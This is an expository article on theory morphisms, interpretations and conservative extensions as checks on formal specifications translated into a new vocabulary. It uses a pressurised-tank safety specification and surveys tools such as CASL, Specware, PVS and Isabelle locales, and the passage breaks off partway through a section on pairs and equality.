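# Theory Morphisms and Conservative Extensions as Checks on Translated Formal Specifications

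## What does it mean to move a specification to a new vocabulary?

A formal specification describes how a system must behave, in a logical language exact enough that its consequences can be proved. It uses a fixed vocabulary of the kinds of thing, properties and operations it may mention. That vocabulary may need to change when engineers add a second sensor, scientists find that a quantity they had measured was really two, or a team replaces its simulation of a plant with a finer one. Someone then has to rewrite the specification in the new terms and show that nothing was lost or added. Mathematical logic and algebraic specification (the branch of computer science that treats a specification as a set of axioms) offer exact ways to check this by comparing what follows from each text. Comparing the texts line by line doesn't help, because they are supposed to differ.

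### The basic terms

The *signature* of a specification is its vocabulary, which consists of sorts (kinds of thing), functions and predicates. For example, a storage tank with a temperature sensor, a pressure gauge and a relief valve that lets gas out can be described with one sort, moments of time, and three predicates over moments: Hot, HighPressure and Open. Open(t) means that the relief valve is open at moment t. A function could be added to give the exact temperature at each moment, but yes-or-no predicates are enough here.

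A *sentence* combines these symbols with the logical ones: ∀ for "every", → for "if … then", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not". For instance,

∀t (Hot(t) → HighPressure(t))

means that at every moment when the tank is hot, its pressure is high. All the tank sentences that follow begin with "at every moment", so the shorter Hot → HighPressure will do. The arrow is weaker than a causal claim. It rules out one situation only, a hot tank without high pressure, and at a moment when the tank is cold it holds whatever the pressure is.

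On its own the sentence is neither true nor false, because nothing yet fixes which moments there are or which of them are hot. A *model* is a structure that gives every symbol of the signature a meaning, so that each sentence is either true or false in it. One model of the tank signature has just two moments, nine o'clock and ten o'clock. At nine the tank is hot, the pressure is high and the valve is open; at ten the tank is cold, the pressure is normal and the valve is shut. Hot → HighPressure is true in this model. If we change the pressure at nine to normal, we get a different model, in which the sentence is false.

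A sentence is a *consequence* of some axioms if it is true in every model in which the axioms are true. From Hot → HighPressure it follows that the tank is not hot at any moment when the pressure is not high. It does not follow that the pressure is high only when the tank is hot, because the axiom is also true in a model with a single moment at which the tank is cold and the pressure is high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* explains the completeness theorem for first-order logic, where "every" ranges over things and not over properties of things: a sentence is a consequence of the axioms exactly when there is a proof of it from them. So for any suspected consequence there is either a proof or a model that refutes it, though the theorem does not guarantee that anyone will find it quickly.

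A *theory* is a signature with a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. Goguen and Burstall, in *Institutions* (1992), call the written list of axioms a *presentation* to distinguish it from the theory. The distinction matters for translation because different presentations can give the same theory. For example, replacing the single axiom Hot → HighPressure with ¬HighPressure → ¬Hot changes the presentation but not the theory.

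In work on safety, a *world model* is the formal description of a system and its surroundings, and a *safety specification* is a formal statement of what must never happen, or must always hold, in that description. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses both terms in a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Its world models can include probabilities and several kinds of uncertainty. The tank's old world model has one axiom, Hot → HighPressure, and its safety specification is Hot → Open, which means that the relief valve is open whenever the tank is hot. The specification is a requirement that the controller's builder has to meet. It does not follow from the world model, because the axiom allows a hot tank with high pressure and a closed valve.

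The word "model" in "world model" is confusing because engineers and logicians use it differently. An engineer's model of a system is a description of it. Logicians would call that description a theory, which has many models of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces both uses to the late Latin *modellus*, a measuring device.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model has to describe the world finely enough to express the safety specification. A specification written for an old world model may therefore not be expressible in a new one. If the new model's signature has no predicate Hot, then Hot → Open is not a sentence of that signature, so it is neither true nor false in the new model.

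### Splitting, merging and redefining

The simplest change of vocabulary is renaming, which raises no logical difficulty. Difficulties arise when the old and new terms do not match one to one in meaning.

A well-known example of a variable that researchers had to split is total blood cholesterol, which doctors once treated as an important factor in heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that trials that changed patients' total cholesterol through diet gave conflicting results, because a higher total went with less heart disease in some trials and more in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol, and the paper reports a scientific consensus that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. A diet that raises either one raises the total. A rule about "raised cholesterol" therefore has no obvious counterpart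 in a vocabulary that separates LDL from HDL, and whoever rewrites the rule has to decide which kind it was about.

A *merge*, conversely, replaces several variables with one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) works through a toy version of the cholesterol case, in which HDL and LDL are each 0 or 1 and, apart from random disturbance, heart disease occurs when LDL is 1 and HDL is 0. If the two are added into a total, a total of 1 covers both a patient with only LDL, who gets the disease, and a patient with only HDL, who does not. No sentence about the total can distinguish these patients, so the merge cannot fully preserve a specification that depends on the difference.

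*Rule-based Generation of Diff Evolution Mappings between Ontology Versions* (Hartung, Groß and Rahm, 2010) defines splitting and merging as inverse changes to ontologies, which in that field are structured catalogues of concepts. In its example, a shop's catalogue merges the categories "DVD-ROM", "CD-RW" and "Other" into a single "Other", and the inverse operation splits "Other" back into the original three. The split restores the list of categories but not the knowledge of which products under "Other" had been CD-RW drives, and the paper leaves the movement of individual items between versions to future work. The items are what matter for a specification, so an inverse for the names does not give an inverse for the sentences.

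A *redefinition*, where a term keeps its name but changes its meaning, is the easiest change to overlook. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If we then give the agent a quantum description of the world, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the description at all. The goal can keep the word "temperature" only if someone redefines it.

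A second example in the same paper is more modest and perhaps more typical. An agent believes that it stands in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end, then learns that the corridor has five. de Blanc thinks it most plausible that the agent should now stand at the new right-hand end, but allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand one step short of it. In the old corridor "the last position" and "the fourth position" were the same place, so nobody had reason to record which one was the goal. Much of the difficulty of translating specifications arises when two notions that coincided in the old vocabulary differ in the new one, and the old text does not settle which was meant.

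### The tank with two sensors

Suppose that engineers replace the tank's single temperature sensor with two, one near the top and one near the bottom. The new signature drops Hot and has TopHot and BottomHot in its place; Open and HighPressure stay as they were. The new world model has two axioms:

TopHot → HighPressure
BottomHot → HighPressure

The safety specification Hot → Open now needs a translation, and that depends on what Hot is to mean. There are at least three candidates:

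- "top or bottom": Hot becomes TopHot ∨ BottomHot, and the specification becomes (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open.
- "top only": Hot becomes TopHot, whatever the temperature at the bottom, and the specification becomes TopHot → Open.
- "top and bottom": Hot becomes TopHot ∧ BottomHot, and the specification becomes (TopHot ∧ BottomHot) → Open.

An engineer could reasonably write either one. "Top only" is the natural choice if the old sensor sat just under the lid, and "top or bottom" is natural if it tripped when any part of the wall got hot. The two are not equivalent, as a list of the four possible situations shows.

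| Top | Bottom | Valve under "top or bottom" | Valve under "top only" | Valve under "top and bottom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | hot | must be open | must be open | must be open |
| hot | cold | must be open | must be open | open or shut |
| cold | hot | must be open | open or shut | open or shut |
| cold | cold | open or shut | open or shut | open or shut |

From strongest to weakest, the specifications are "top or bottom", "top only" and "top and bottom". Each implies the next, and neither implication can be reversed. A single moment at which only the bottom is hot, the pressure is high and the valve is shut satisfies the new world model and "top only" but violates "top or bottom". If only the top is hot instead, the resulting model satisfies "top and bottom" but violates "top only".

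Reading Hot as "top and bottom" gives a weaker specification here than reading it as "top or bottom", though people often expect the reverse because "and" is the more demanding condition. Hot stands to the left of the arrow, where it determines when the valve must be opened, so the duty applies less often when Hot is harder to satisfy. The order reverses in a specification with Hot on the right, such as Open → Hot (the valve is open only when the tank is hot, so as not to waste gas), where "top and bottom" gives the strongest version. An engineer therefore cannot pick the most cautious reading of a word once and use it everywhere.

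The order also depends on taking "top only" to mean just TopHot. If it instead means "the top is hot and the bottom is not", the specification becomes (TopHot ∧ ¬BottomHot) → Open. Neither that specification nor the "top and bottom" one implies the other, because they require Open in different situations, so the order no longer holds.

### Two questions about consequences

"Lost nothing and added nothing" can now be made exact. Let the old theory be the old world model together with the old safety specification, and the new theory the new world model together with whatever specification the engineers have written for it. Let τ be the chosen translation, which turns each sentence φ of the old signature into a sentence τ(φ) of the new one. There are two things to ask:

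1. *Is anything lost?* For every φ that follows from the old theory, does τ(φ) follow from the new theory?
2. *Is anything added?* For every φ whose translation τ(φ) follows from the new theory, did φ already follow from the old theory?

Suppose the engineers interpret Hot as "top or bottom" but write TopHot → Open in the new specification. The old theory implied Hot → Open. The new theory does not imply its translation, (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → Open, because it allows the valve to be shut when only the bottom is hot.

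Suppose they write HighPressure → Open instead, because they think pressure is the real danger. Nothing is lost this time, because the pressure is high if either part of the tank is hot, and the valve is open if the pressure is high. But HighPressure → Open is also a sentence of the old signature, which the translation leaves unchanged, and it did not follow from the old theory. The new specification therefore forbids a cold tank at high pressure with its valve shut, which the old one allowed. Perhaps this should be forbidden, but then the engineers have changed the specification as well as translated it.

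The questions are independent, and they differ in difficulty. The first reduces to one proof obligation for each old axiom, which covers all the consequences even though there are infinitely many. The second has no such general shortcut; logicians study it mainly through conservative extensions, which are enlarged theories with no new consequences in the old vocabulary. Goguen and Burstall show that if a sentence follows from some axioms, its translation follows from the translated axioms, but the converse can fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* gives an example in which a translation merges two symbols into one. The same failure occurs with the tank if someone merges the two sensors back into a single Hot. "The top is cold and the bottom is hot" is possible, but after the merge it becomes "the tank is not hot and the tank is hot", a contradiction, from which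 everything follows.

Both questions also make sense only once τ is specified. For example, TopHot → Open loses part of the original requirement if Hot means "top or bottom", but none of it if Hot means "top only".

The tools for answering these questions come from two traditions. Logicians had long interpreted one theory within another, as Beltrami and Poincaré did with hyperbolic geometry in Euclidean geometry. Enayat, in *Interpretations and Mathematical Logic*, credits the general notion for first-order theories to Alfred Tarski and his colleagues, who used it to prove that certain theories are undecidable. In computer science, algebraic specification began with a few papers between 1974 and 1976, which, according to Sannella and Tarlecki (1988), in *Specifications in an Arbitrary Institution*, used equations over several sorts as their logic. Many other logics soon came into use, and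 in the late 1970s Goguen and Burstall responded with a general account of changing signature in any of them. Maibaum, Veloso and Sadler, in *A Theory of Abstract Data Types for Program Development*, then brought interpretations and conservative extensions from logic into program design. They made a practical objection to some of the algebraic methods of the day. When a programmer implemented one specification in terms of another, only properties stated without variables were sure to carry over, so a proof of correctness finished before that step might no longer hold after it.

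## What is a theory morphism, and what has to be proved for one?

Proving the translated axioms in the target theory is enough to show that every theorem of the source theory still holds after translation, provided that changing the vocabulary preserves truth. Goguen and Burstall stated this condition precisely in terms of how a change of symbols affects sentences and models.

### How symbols, sentences and models change

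A *signature morphism* maps each sort, function and predicate of one signature to a symbol of the same kind in another, so that the sorts of arguments and results still match after the map. For example, a signature for partial orders might have one sort, E, and one predicate, le, where le(x, y) means that x comes before y or equals it. A signature for the integers might have a sort Int, predicates ≤ and <, a constant 0 and a function +. A signature morphism that sends E to Int can send le to ≤ or <, because both take two integers and give a truth value, but not to +, which gives an integer.

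The map does not have to use every symbol of the new signature (0 and + are unused here), and it may send two old symbols to the same new one. Axioms are not involved yet, so a signature morphism guarantees only that translated sentences are grammatical.

We translate a sentence by replacing each old symbol with its image and leaving the variables and logical symbols unchanged. Thus ∀x le(x, x) becomes ∀x (x ≤ x), where x now ranges over integers.

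Models are translated in the opposite direction, from the new signature to the old one. A model of the integer signature gives a meaning to ≤, and we use that meaning for le. The resulting model of the old signature is called the *reduct*. In Sannella and Tarlecki's definition for algebras, the reduct's elements of sort E are the new model's elements of the sort that E maps to, and the other symbols are treated likewise. The reduct of the ordinary integers has the integers as its elements and ≤ as its order, and it has no addition. Models can't in general be translated forward, because a partially ordered set does not determine how to add its elements.

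In the tank example, suppose the map sends Hot to TopHot and leaves Open and HighPressure as they are. The reduct of a new model has the same moments, with Hot true when the top is hot, and omits the bottom temperature. It is the record the old instruments would have made if the old sensor had been at the top. Two new models that differ only in bottom temperature have the same reduct.

### The satisfaction condition

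Let σ be a signature morphism, φ a sentence of the old signature and M′ a model of the new one. Write M′↾σ for the reduct and ⊨ for "satisfies". The satisfaction condition is

M′ ⊨ σ(φ) if and only if M′↾σ ⊨ φ.

A new model satisfies the translated sentence exactly when its reduct satisfies the original. Goguen and Burstall's slogan for this is "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

In first-order logic we can check the condition by starting from the simplest sentences and building up. It holds for le(a, b) because the reduct is defined to give le the same meaning that M′ gives to the image of le. If it holds for φ and for ψ, it holds for ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ, whose truth depends only on the truth of φ and ψ. It also holds for quantified sentences, because "every x of sort E" in the reduct ranges over the same elements as "every x of sort Int" in M′.

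An *institution* is a logic in which the satisfaction condition holds for every signature morphism. It consists of signatures, signature morphisms, the sentences and models of each signature, and a relation of satisfaction between those models and sentences. The definition does not specify what sentences and models are made of, so a result that uses only the definition applies to many logics at once. Goguen and Burstall verify the condition for first-order logic, equational logic, and Horn-clause logic, whose sentences are rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". They leave rules of proof out of the definition because some institutions have no natural complete set of them.

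### Why the axioms are enough

A *theory morphism* is a signature morphism that translates every axiom of the source theory into a theorem of the target theory. Each translated axiom is a proof obligation. Goguen and Burstall's definition requires every sentence of the source theory, including the consequences of its axioms, to translate into a theorem, but their Presentation Lemma shows that checking only the axioms is equivalent.

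The proof is short. Suppose that σ meets all its obligations and that φ follows from the source axioms.

1. Take any model M′ of the target theory. Since the obligations hold, every translated source axiom is true in M′.
2. By the satisfaction condition, every source axiom is true in the reduct of M′.
3. φ follows from those axioms, so φ is true in the reduct as well.
4. By the satisfaction condition again, σ(φ) is true in M′.

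M′ could have been any model of the target theory, so σ(φ) follows from the target theory.

The argument uses the satisfaction condition twice, and it breaks down in a logic without it. An example is a logic in which "every" ranges only over things named in the signature. Suppose the old signature names one tank, A, and the old theory's only axiom is that A is intact. It follows that every tank is intact. The new signature also names a tank B, but the new theory has the same axiom and no axiom about B. The translation leaves the wording of the axiom and the theorem unchanged, but the theorem no longer follows because "every tank" now includes B. Anyone who checks a translation axiom by axiom therefore relies on the satisfaction condition and should know that the logic meets it.

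Step 2 also shows that the reduct of any model of the target theory is a model of the source theory, so if the target has a model, the source has one too. Farmer (1994), in *Theory Interpretation in Simple Type Theory*, calls this relative satisfiability, and logicians have long used it to show that one theory is consistent if another is.

The direction of the map between models is easy to get wrong. In *Specware* (1994), Srinivas and Jüllig say that a specification B refines a specification A if some construction, such as taking reducts, produces models of A from models of B. In *Integrating Isabelle/HOL with Specware*, Westfold reverses the direction, with a target model for every source model. That can't be right in general, because a set of two incomparable elements is a partial order but is not the reduct of the integers under ≤.

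A bad translation can also pass the check if the new theory contradicts itself. Such a theory has no models, so every sentence follows from it, and every obligation is provable. If all the obligations are suspiciously easy to prove, an engineer should first make sure that the new theory has a model.

### Partial orders mapped to the integers

Smith, in *Specware Technologies*, uses partial orders and the integers to introduce specification morphisms, and the example is small enough to work through completely. A partial order has three axioms:

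- Reflexivity: ∀x le(x, x)
- Transitivity: ∀x ∀y ∀z (le(x, y) ∧ le(y, z) → le(x, z))
- Antisymmetry: ∀x ∀y (le(x, y) ∧ le(y, x) → x = y)

Mapping E to Int and le to ≤ turns the three axioms into three obligations about integers. We can prove them using the fact that x ≤ y exactly when y − x is one of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Reflexivity becomes ∀x (x ≤ x), which holds because x − x is 0. For transitivity, if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then y − x and z − y are both 0 or more. Their sum, z − x, is therefore also 0 or more, so x ≤ z. For antisymmetry, if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then y − x and its negative are both 0 or more. This is possible only if y − x is 0, so x = y. The map is therefore a theory morphism.

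Every theorem about partial orders is now a theorem about integers. For instance, two elements of a partial order have at most one greatest lower bound. A lower bound is an element that comes before or equals each of the two, and it is the greatest if every other lower bound comes before it. If i and j were both greatest lower bounds, each would come before or equal the other, so they would be equal by antisymmetry. Nobody has to repeat this proof for the integers, where the greatest lower bound of two numbers is the smaller one.

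For any integers x and y, it is also true that either x ≤ y or y ≤ x, which need not hold in a partial order. So the target theory implies more than the source does, even in the source's own vocabulary. Proving the three obligations does not reveal this.

Now send le to < instead. The types still match, so this is a signature morphism, and we get three new obligations.

| Axiom | With le sent to ≤ | With le sent to < |
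|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | x ≤ x: holds | x < x: fails, for example at x = 0 |
| Transitivity | holds | holds |
| Antisymmetry | holds | holds, because x < y and y < x are never both true |

One failed obligation is enough to stop the map from being a theory morphism, but some theorems still carry over. Transitivity and antisymmetry hold under <, and so does anything that follows from those two alone. This includes the result about greatest lower bounds, since its proof doesn't use reflexivity. That result holds only vacuously, because a greatest lower bound under < would have to be less than itself, so no two integers have one. When an obligation fails, it is therefore worth finding out which theorems depend on that axiom before discarding the translation. Farmer's paper repairs the map in the natural way, by translating "x ≤ y" as the formula "x < y or x = y".

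A map can also meet all its obligations without being the one its author intended. *`View' as used by Goguen*, a page at the University of Texas, maps the order of a partially ordered set to the relation "divides" on the natural numbers. Every number divides itself, divisibility is transitive, and two natural numbers that divide each other are equal, so all three obligations hold, although 3 does not come before 5 in this order. Someone who wanted the usual order and chose "divides" by mistake would get no warning. On the integers, the mistake would happen to be caught, because 2 and −2 divide each other without being equal.

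### How tools produce the obligations

Writing out obligations by hand is tedious and leads to copying mistakes, so several specification languages and proof systems generate them from the symbol map. The user still has to write the map and prove whatever the system can't prove automatically. The systems differ in how they treat symbols the map omits and what happens after the proofs are complete.

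In CASL, the Common Algebraic Specification Language, a theory morphism is declared as a *view*, which names a source specification, a target specification and a symbol map. CoFI's *Nat_List_with_Order* (1998), an example in the language's documentation, declares a view from partial orders to ordered natural numbers. Its map only has to send the sort Elem to the sort Nat, because the order predicate keeps its name. A comment in the example says that the view in effect requires the specification of ordered numbers to describe a partial order, and that this would be worth declaring even if nobody used the view afterwards.

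Proving that a one-line view is correct may take more thought than writing it. *Concepts from Order Theory* (Roggenbach, 1999) declares a view from partial orders to Boolean algebras, which are structures with operations that behave like "and" and "or". The view defines x ≤ y as x ∩ y = x, where ∩ is the operation like "and". Reflexivity is then the law x ∩ x = x. Antisymmetry holds because ∩ is commutative, so x ∩ y = x and y ∩ x = y give x = y. For transitivity, if x ∩ y = x and y ∩ z = y, then x ∩ z = (x ∩ y) ∩ z = x ∩ (y ∩ z) = x ∩ y = x. CASL is only a language, so the user needs a separate tool to record and prove such obligations. *HETS User Guide* (Mossakowski, 2004) describes one such tool, Hets, which draws a red link for an open obligation and a green one for a proved obligation.

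Specware, a system from the Kestrel Institute, builds software by stepwise refinement. The user starts from an abstract specification and moves towards executable code through a series of morphisms. Westfold connected Specware to Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover, through a translator, and gives a small example. Specification A declares a function f on the natural numbers, with the axiom that f(x) > 0 for every x. Specification B defines a function g by g(i) = i + 2. The morphism sends f to g. From this the translator writes an Isabelle file that imports B and states one theorem, g(x) > 0. The user adds a one-line proof script that unfolds the definition of g and calls Isabelle's automatic tactic. If the user writes no script, the translator inserts a call to the automatic tactic, which Westfold found is enough to prove many simple obligations.

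When a proof fails, the user has to work out whether the obligation is false or merely too hard for the prover. Westfold reports that false obligations are common while a specification is in development, because it is incomplete or its author has made a mistake. Specware's earlier prover, SNARK, worked in a format so different from Specware's language that users had trouble understanding its failures, which was one reason for switching provers. Trying the link to the new prover on tutorial examples and Specware's libraries revealed several subtle bugs in the specifications.

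The link between Specware and Isabelle is also a change of vocabulary and carries the same risks. Both write subtraction with a minus sign, but subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives −2 in Specware and 0 in Isabelle. Westfold's translator therefore uses Isabelle's version only where the surrounding expression needs a natural number, since a separate obligation then rules out negative results. A wrong entry in the translator's table of symbols could cause a false obligation to be accepted as proved. The translator also doesn't make full use of the preservation theorem. It generates the obligations for the axioms but doesn't then add the source's other theorems to the target, although Westfold notes that they hold there.

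Theory morphisms can be chained, because if each one translates theorems into theorems, so does the whole chain. Smith applies this to developing code from an initial specification. If the obligations for every specification and every morphism are provable, and the final translation into code preserves the definitions, then the code terminates on all legal inputs and has the properties that the initial specification requires. Smith lists the code generators, the compilers and the underlying machine as remaining concerns. Specware is still available, and Kestrel Institute's *What is Specware?* lists the link to Isabelle/HOL among Specware's parts.

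IMPS, an interactive system from the 1990s for proofs in mathematics and software assurance, let users carry theorems from one theory to another. Farmer, Guttman and Thayer (1992), in *Little Theories*, argued for developing different portions of mathematics in separate small theories linked by interpretations, instead of in one large theory such as set theory. Guttman (1993), in *Re: a multilingual approach*, a message to a mailing list, gives the example of a fixed-point theorem. Under certain conditions, a function that preserves an order maps some element to itself. IMPS users proved this once, in a theory of complete partial orders. Reading the order as inclusion between sets then leads to a well-known theorem about the sizes of sets, and reading it as ≤ on the real numbers leads to a variant of the intermediate value theorem.

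IMPS users have to maintain their maps, because a new definition in the source theory can break an existing interpretation by adding a symbol for which the map has no image (Farmer 2000, *An Infrastructure for Intertheory Reasoning*). The system can replace the symbol with its translated definition, which may make sentences much longer. It can create a matching definition in the target theory, which may produce duplicates when several theories map into the same one. It can also leave the user to extend the map by hand. Farmer's experience with IMPS suggested a mixture of all three. Betzendahl and Kohlhase, who set out to rescue the IMPS library, report in *Translating the IMPS theory library to MMT/OMDoc* that the system is no longer under development.

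PVS, a verification system from SRI International, generates proof obligations when a user imports a theory under a mapping. NASA's PVS lecture *Theory Interpretations* takes a theory of one operation with an identity and inverses and maps it once to the real numbers with addition and 0, and once to the nonzero real numbers with multiplication and 1. PVS generates three obligations for each mapping, and all six are true.

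In PVS, an axiom becomes an obligation only if its translation contains no unmapped symbol of the source; otherwise it stays an axiom (Owre and Shankar, 2001, *Theory Interpretations in PVS*). In one of the paper's examples, the user maps the elements of a group to the nonzero reals and the group operation to multiplication, but only renames the identity and leaves the inverse unmapped. PVS then generates an obligation for associativity and keeps the other two axioms as assumptions. A user can therefore prove every obligation while some source axioms are still assumed, so the user should also check for remaining axioms. Owre and Shankar list a tool for finding them as future work.

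Owre and Shankar also describe a clock synchronization algorithm that developers had specified in EHDM, an earlier SRI system. The developers later used a mapping to show that the specification was consistent, but it still contained a wrong symbol that excluded a set of perfectly synchronized clocks. The mapping had shown that some clocks satisfied the axioms, and nobody had tried mapping the theory to the ideal ones. Owre and Shankar aptly compare this use of interpretations to testing, since mapping a theory to one example shows only that the theory allows that example. Other important cases have to be checked with their own mappings.

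Isabelle's mechanism, the *locale*, probably takes the least effort for someone already using Isabelle. A locale is a named set of parameters and assumptions, with the theorems proved from them. In *Tutorial to Locales and Locale Interpretation*, Ballarin (2010) declares a locale for partial orders, with the same three axioms as above, and interprets its order as ≤ on the integers. Isabelle generates a single goal, that ≤ is a partial order, which unfolds into the three obligations. One line of proof script proves all three. Isabelle then makes every theorem of the locale available for the integers under a new name, including any later proved in the locale. To show that the integers also form a lattice, which is a partial order with greatest lower bounds and least upper bounds, Ballarin has to prove only that the two bounds exist, because Isabelle reuses the earlier result.

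Defined symbols can add a small proof obligation. Ballarin's locale defines a strict order, "x comes before y and differs from it", and the integers already have a symbol, <, for the same relation. Isabelle will not replace one with the other until the user has proved that they agree. The proof guards against assuming that two symbols mean the same thing because they look as if they should.

### The tank again

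The old world model of the tank has the axiom Hot → HighPressure. The new one has TopHot → HighPressure and BottomHot → HighPressure. HighPressure and Open keep their names, so the engineers only have to decide where to send Hot. Only the "top only" reading is strictly a signature morphism, because it sends Hot to a single predicate. For the other two readings, the engineers can add a predicate to the new signature, define it by the formula they want, and send Hot to it. Srinivas and Jüllig handle such cases this way in Specware.

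There is one old axiom, so each reading has one obligation:

- "Top or bottom": (TopHot ∨ BottomHot) → HighPressure. If the top is hot, the pressure is high by one new axiom, and if the bottom is hot, it is high by the other.
- "Top only": TopHot → HighPressure. This is itself an axiom of the new world model.
- "Top and bottom": (TopHot ∧ BottomHot) → HighPressure. Either new axiom is enough.

All three readings pass, so whichever one the engineers choose, the translation of everything that followed from the old world model follows from the new one. This establishes "no less" for the world model but gives no reason to prefer one reading to another.

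The check excludes some maps. Mapping Hot to Open gives the obligation Open → HighPressure, which is false if the valve is ever open while both parts of the tank are cold and the pressure is normal. But the check also accepts absurd maps. Mapping Hot to HighPressure gives HighPressure → HighPressure, which is true of any tank, even though heat and high pressure are different properties.

The check is also easier to pass with a narrow reading of Hot. Hot is to the left of the arrow in the old axiom, so if a reading passes, any narrower reading, which makes Hot true less often, passes too. A reading on which the tank is never hot always passes. Hot is also on the left in the safety specification, Hot → Open, so the readings that pass most easily require the valve to open least often.

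More axioms would help if they use Hot in other ways. Suppose the tank has a heater at the bottom, and the old world model also contained HeaterOn → Hot, while the new one contains HeaterOn → BottomHot. Reading Hot as "top or bottom" still passes the check, but "top only" and "top and bottom" now fail because the heater may be on while the top is cold. Each axiom that connects Hot with something else may expose another wrong reading.

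The preservation theorem does not carry over the safety specification, because the specification doesn't follow from the old world model. The engineers can add Hot → Open to the old axioms, which makes its translation one more obligation to prove. If they obtained the new specification by translating the old one, they meet this obligation automatically under any reading, since the translated sentence is already an axiom of the new theory. If they wrote the new specification separately, the obligation can fail, as it does in the earlier case of TopHot → Open paired with "top or bottom". The failure shows that the reading and the specification do not match, but only someone who knows where the old sensor was can say which is wrong.

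## What if a variable is split, redefined or given a different range?

Signature morphisms only replace one symbol with another, which is too narrow for a reading such as "top or bottom". An *interpretation* is a more general translation that may replace a symbol with a whole formula and restrict what "every" ranges over, provided that theorems of the old theory still translate into theorems of the new one. Interpretations cover most splits and redefinitions, but they give engineers more to prove and more ways to change a specification by accident.

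### Replacing a symbol with a formula or a term

We interpret a predicate by writing a formula of the new signature with one free variable for each argument. For Hot(t), the formula could be TopHot(t) ∨ BottomHot(t). We then replace Hot with this formula in every sentence.

Mossakowski, Krumnack and Maibaum, in *What Is a Derived Signature Morphism?*, give an example from algebra in which no single symbol can translate an operation. Boolean algebra has an operation ∨ that behaves like "or". A Boolean ring describes the same structures with + and ·, where 1 + 1 = 0, so + behaves like "one or the other but not both". Translating ∨ as + would turn the law x ∨ x = x into x + x = x, which is false when x is 1. The correct translation of x ∨ y is the term x + y + x·y, which is 1 when x and y are both 1.

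A change of units works the same way. Suppose the old signature has a function celsius(t), the temperature in °C at moment t, and the specification limits it to 90 °C with the formula ∀t (celsius(t) ≤ 90). If the new signature has kelvin(t) instead, we translate celsius(t) as kelvin(t) − 273.15. The limit becomes kelvin(t) − 273.15 ≤ 90, which is the same as kelvin(t) ≤ 363.15.

The conversion applies to each occurrence of the symbol, not to each number in the text. Suppose another requirement limits the temperature rise from one moment to the next to 5 degrees: celsius(next(t)) − celsius(t) ≤ 5. When we translate both readings, the two offsets cancel, and the limit is still 5. Adding 273.15 to every number of degrees in the document would instead allow a rise of 278.15.

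Renaming celsius to kelvin without converting the values is also a signature morphism, and the proof obligations may not expose the mistake. If the old world model's only temperature axiom is that nothing is colder than absolute zero, celsius(t) ≥ −273.15, then the renamed axiom is kelvin(t) ≥ −273.15. This follows from kelvin(t) ≥ 0, so the proof obligation is met despite the mistake. An axiom that gives a specific temperature, such as that the water in the tank boils at 100 °C under normal pressure, would expose the mistake, because the renamed axiom would put the boiling point at 100 K, which is false.

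A new range can break a translation even if the conversion formula is right. Suppose the old sensor read from 0 to 150 °C and the old world model has the axiom 0 ≤ celsius(t) ≤ 150, while the new sensor reads from 200 to 500 K. The translated axiom is 273.15 ≤ kelvin(t) ≤ 423.15, which fails because the new sensor can read 450 K. The engineers could instead translate celsius(t) as the reading the old sensor would have given, which is 0 below its range, 150 above it and kelvin(t) − 273.15 in between. The axiom then holds, and the 90 °C limit still becomes 363.15 K because 90 lies inside the old range. But a limit of 150 °C would be useless, because the translated reading never exceeds 150 however hot the tank gets.

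When the old value is easier to describe than to compute, we can translate "celsius(t) = y" as a formula about t and y. *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (2022) defines an interpretation so that, for every t, some y must satisfy the formula. There must also be only one such y, because "if celsius(t) is y and celsius(t) is z, then y = z" is a theorem about any function. With two sensors, "y is the top reading or the bottom reading" fails the uniqueness requirement when the readings differ, while "y is the higher of the two readings" meets both requirements.

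### Extra moments

Suppose the old world model had one moment per minute and the new one has one per second. The old requirement ∀t (Hot(t) → Open(t)) applied only to full minutes, because the old model had no other moments. To keep its meaning, we need a *domain formula*, which picks out the new objects that correspond to old ones. Here it is Minute(t), which is true when t is a full minute.

In the definition that Friedman and Visser (2025), in *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy*, use, "every t" becomes "every t that satisfies the domain formula", and "some t" becomes "some t that satisfies the domain formula". If A′ is the translation of A, then

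∀t A becomes ∀t (Minute(t) → A′)
∃t A becomes ∃t (Minute(t) ∧ A′).

With Hot as "top or bottom", the safety specification is now

∀t (Minute(t) → ((TopHot(t) ∨ BottomHot(t)) → Open(t))).

Forgetting the restriction makes the specification stronger. Suppose the tank gets hot twenty seconds after nine o'clock and the valve takes fifteen seconds to open. The valve is open by one minute past nine, so this behaviour satisfies the restricted specification, but it violates the unrestricted one because the tank was hot for fifteen seconds while the valve was shut. A requirement with "some" becomes weaker instead. Without the restriction, opening the valve briefly between two full minutes would be enough to satisfy "The valve is open at some moment".

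The stronger safety specification implies the exact translation, so only a check for additions would reveal that it is stronger. The engineers may well prefer the stronger version, because the exact translation allows the tank to be hot with the valve shut for up to 59 seconds at a time. The old model could not represent what happened between its moments, and an exact translation preserves that gap.

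If no moment satisfied the domain formula Minute(t), every restricted "every" sentence, including the safety specification, would be true for lack of counterexamples. *Piecewise Interpretations in Many-Sorted Logic* (Zayton, 2026) therefore requires a proof in the target theory that the domain is not empty. Translated functions must also take moments in the domain to moments in the domain. If next(t) used to mean the next minute, it has to become the moment sixty seconds later, because the next second after a full minute is outside the domain.

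### Pairs, equality and pieces

One old object may correspond to several new ones taken together. Suppose the new world model has no sort for moments and records time as a day and an hour numbered from 0 to 24. We can translate each old moment as a pair (d, h), so "every moment" becomes "every day d and every hour h from 0 to 24". Each predicate on moments becomes a formula about d and h.

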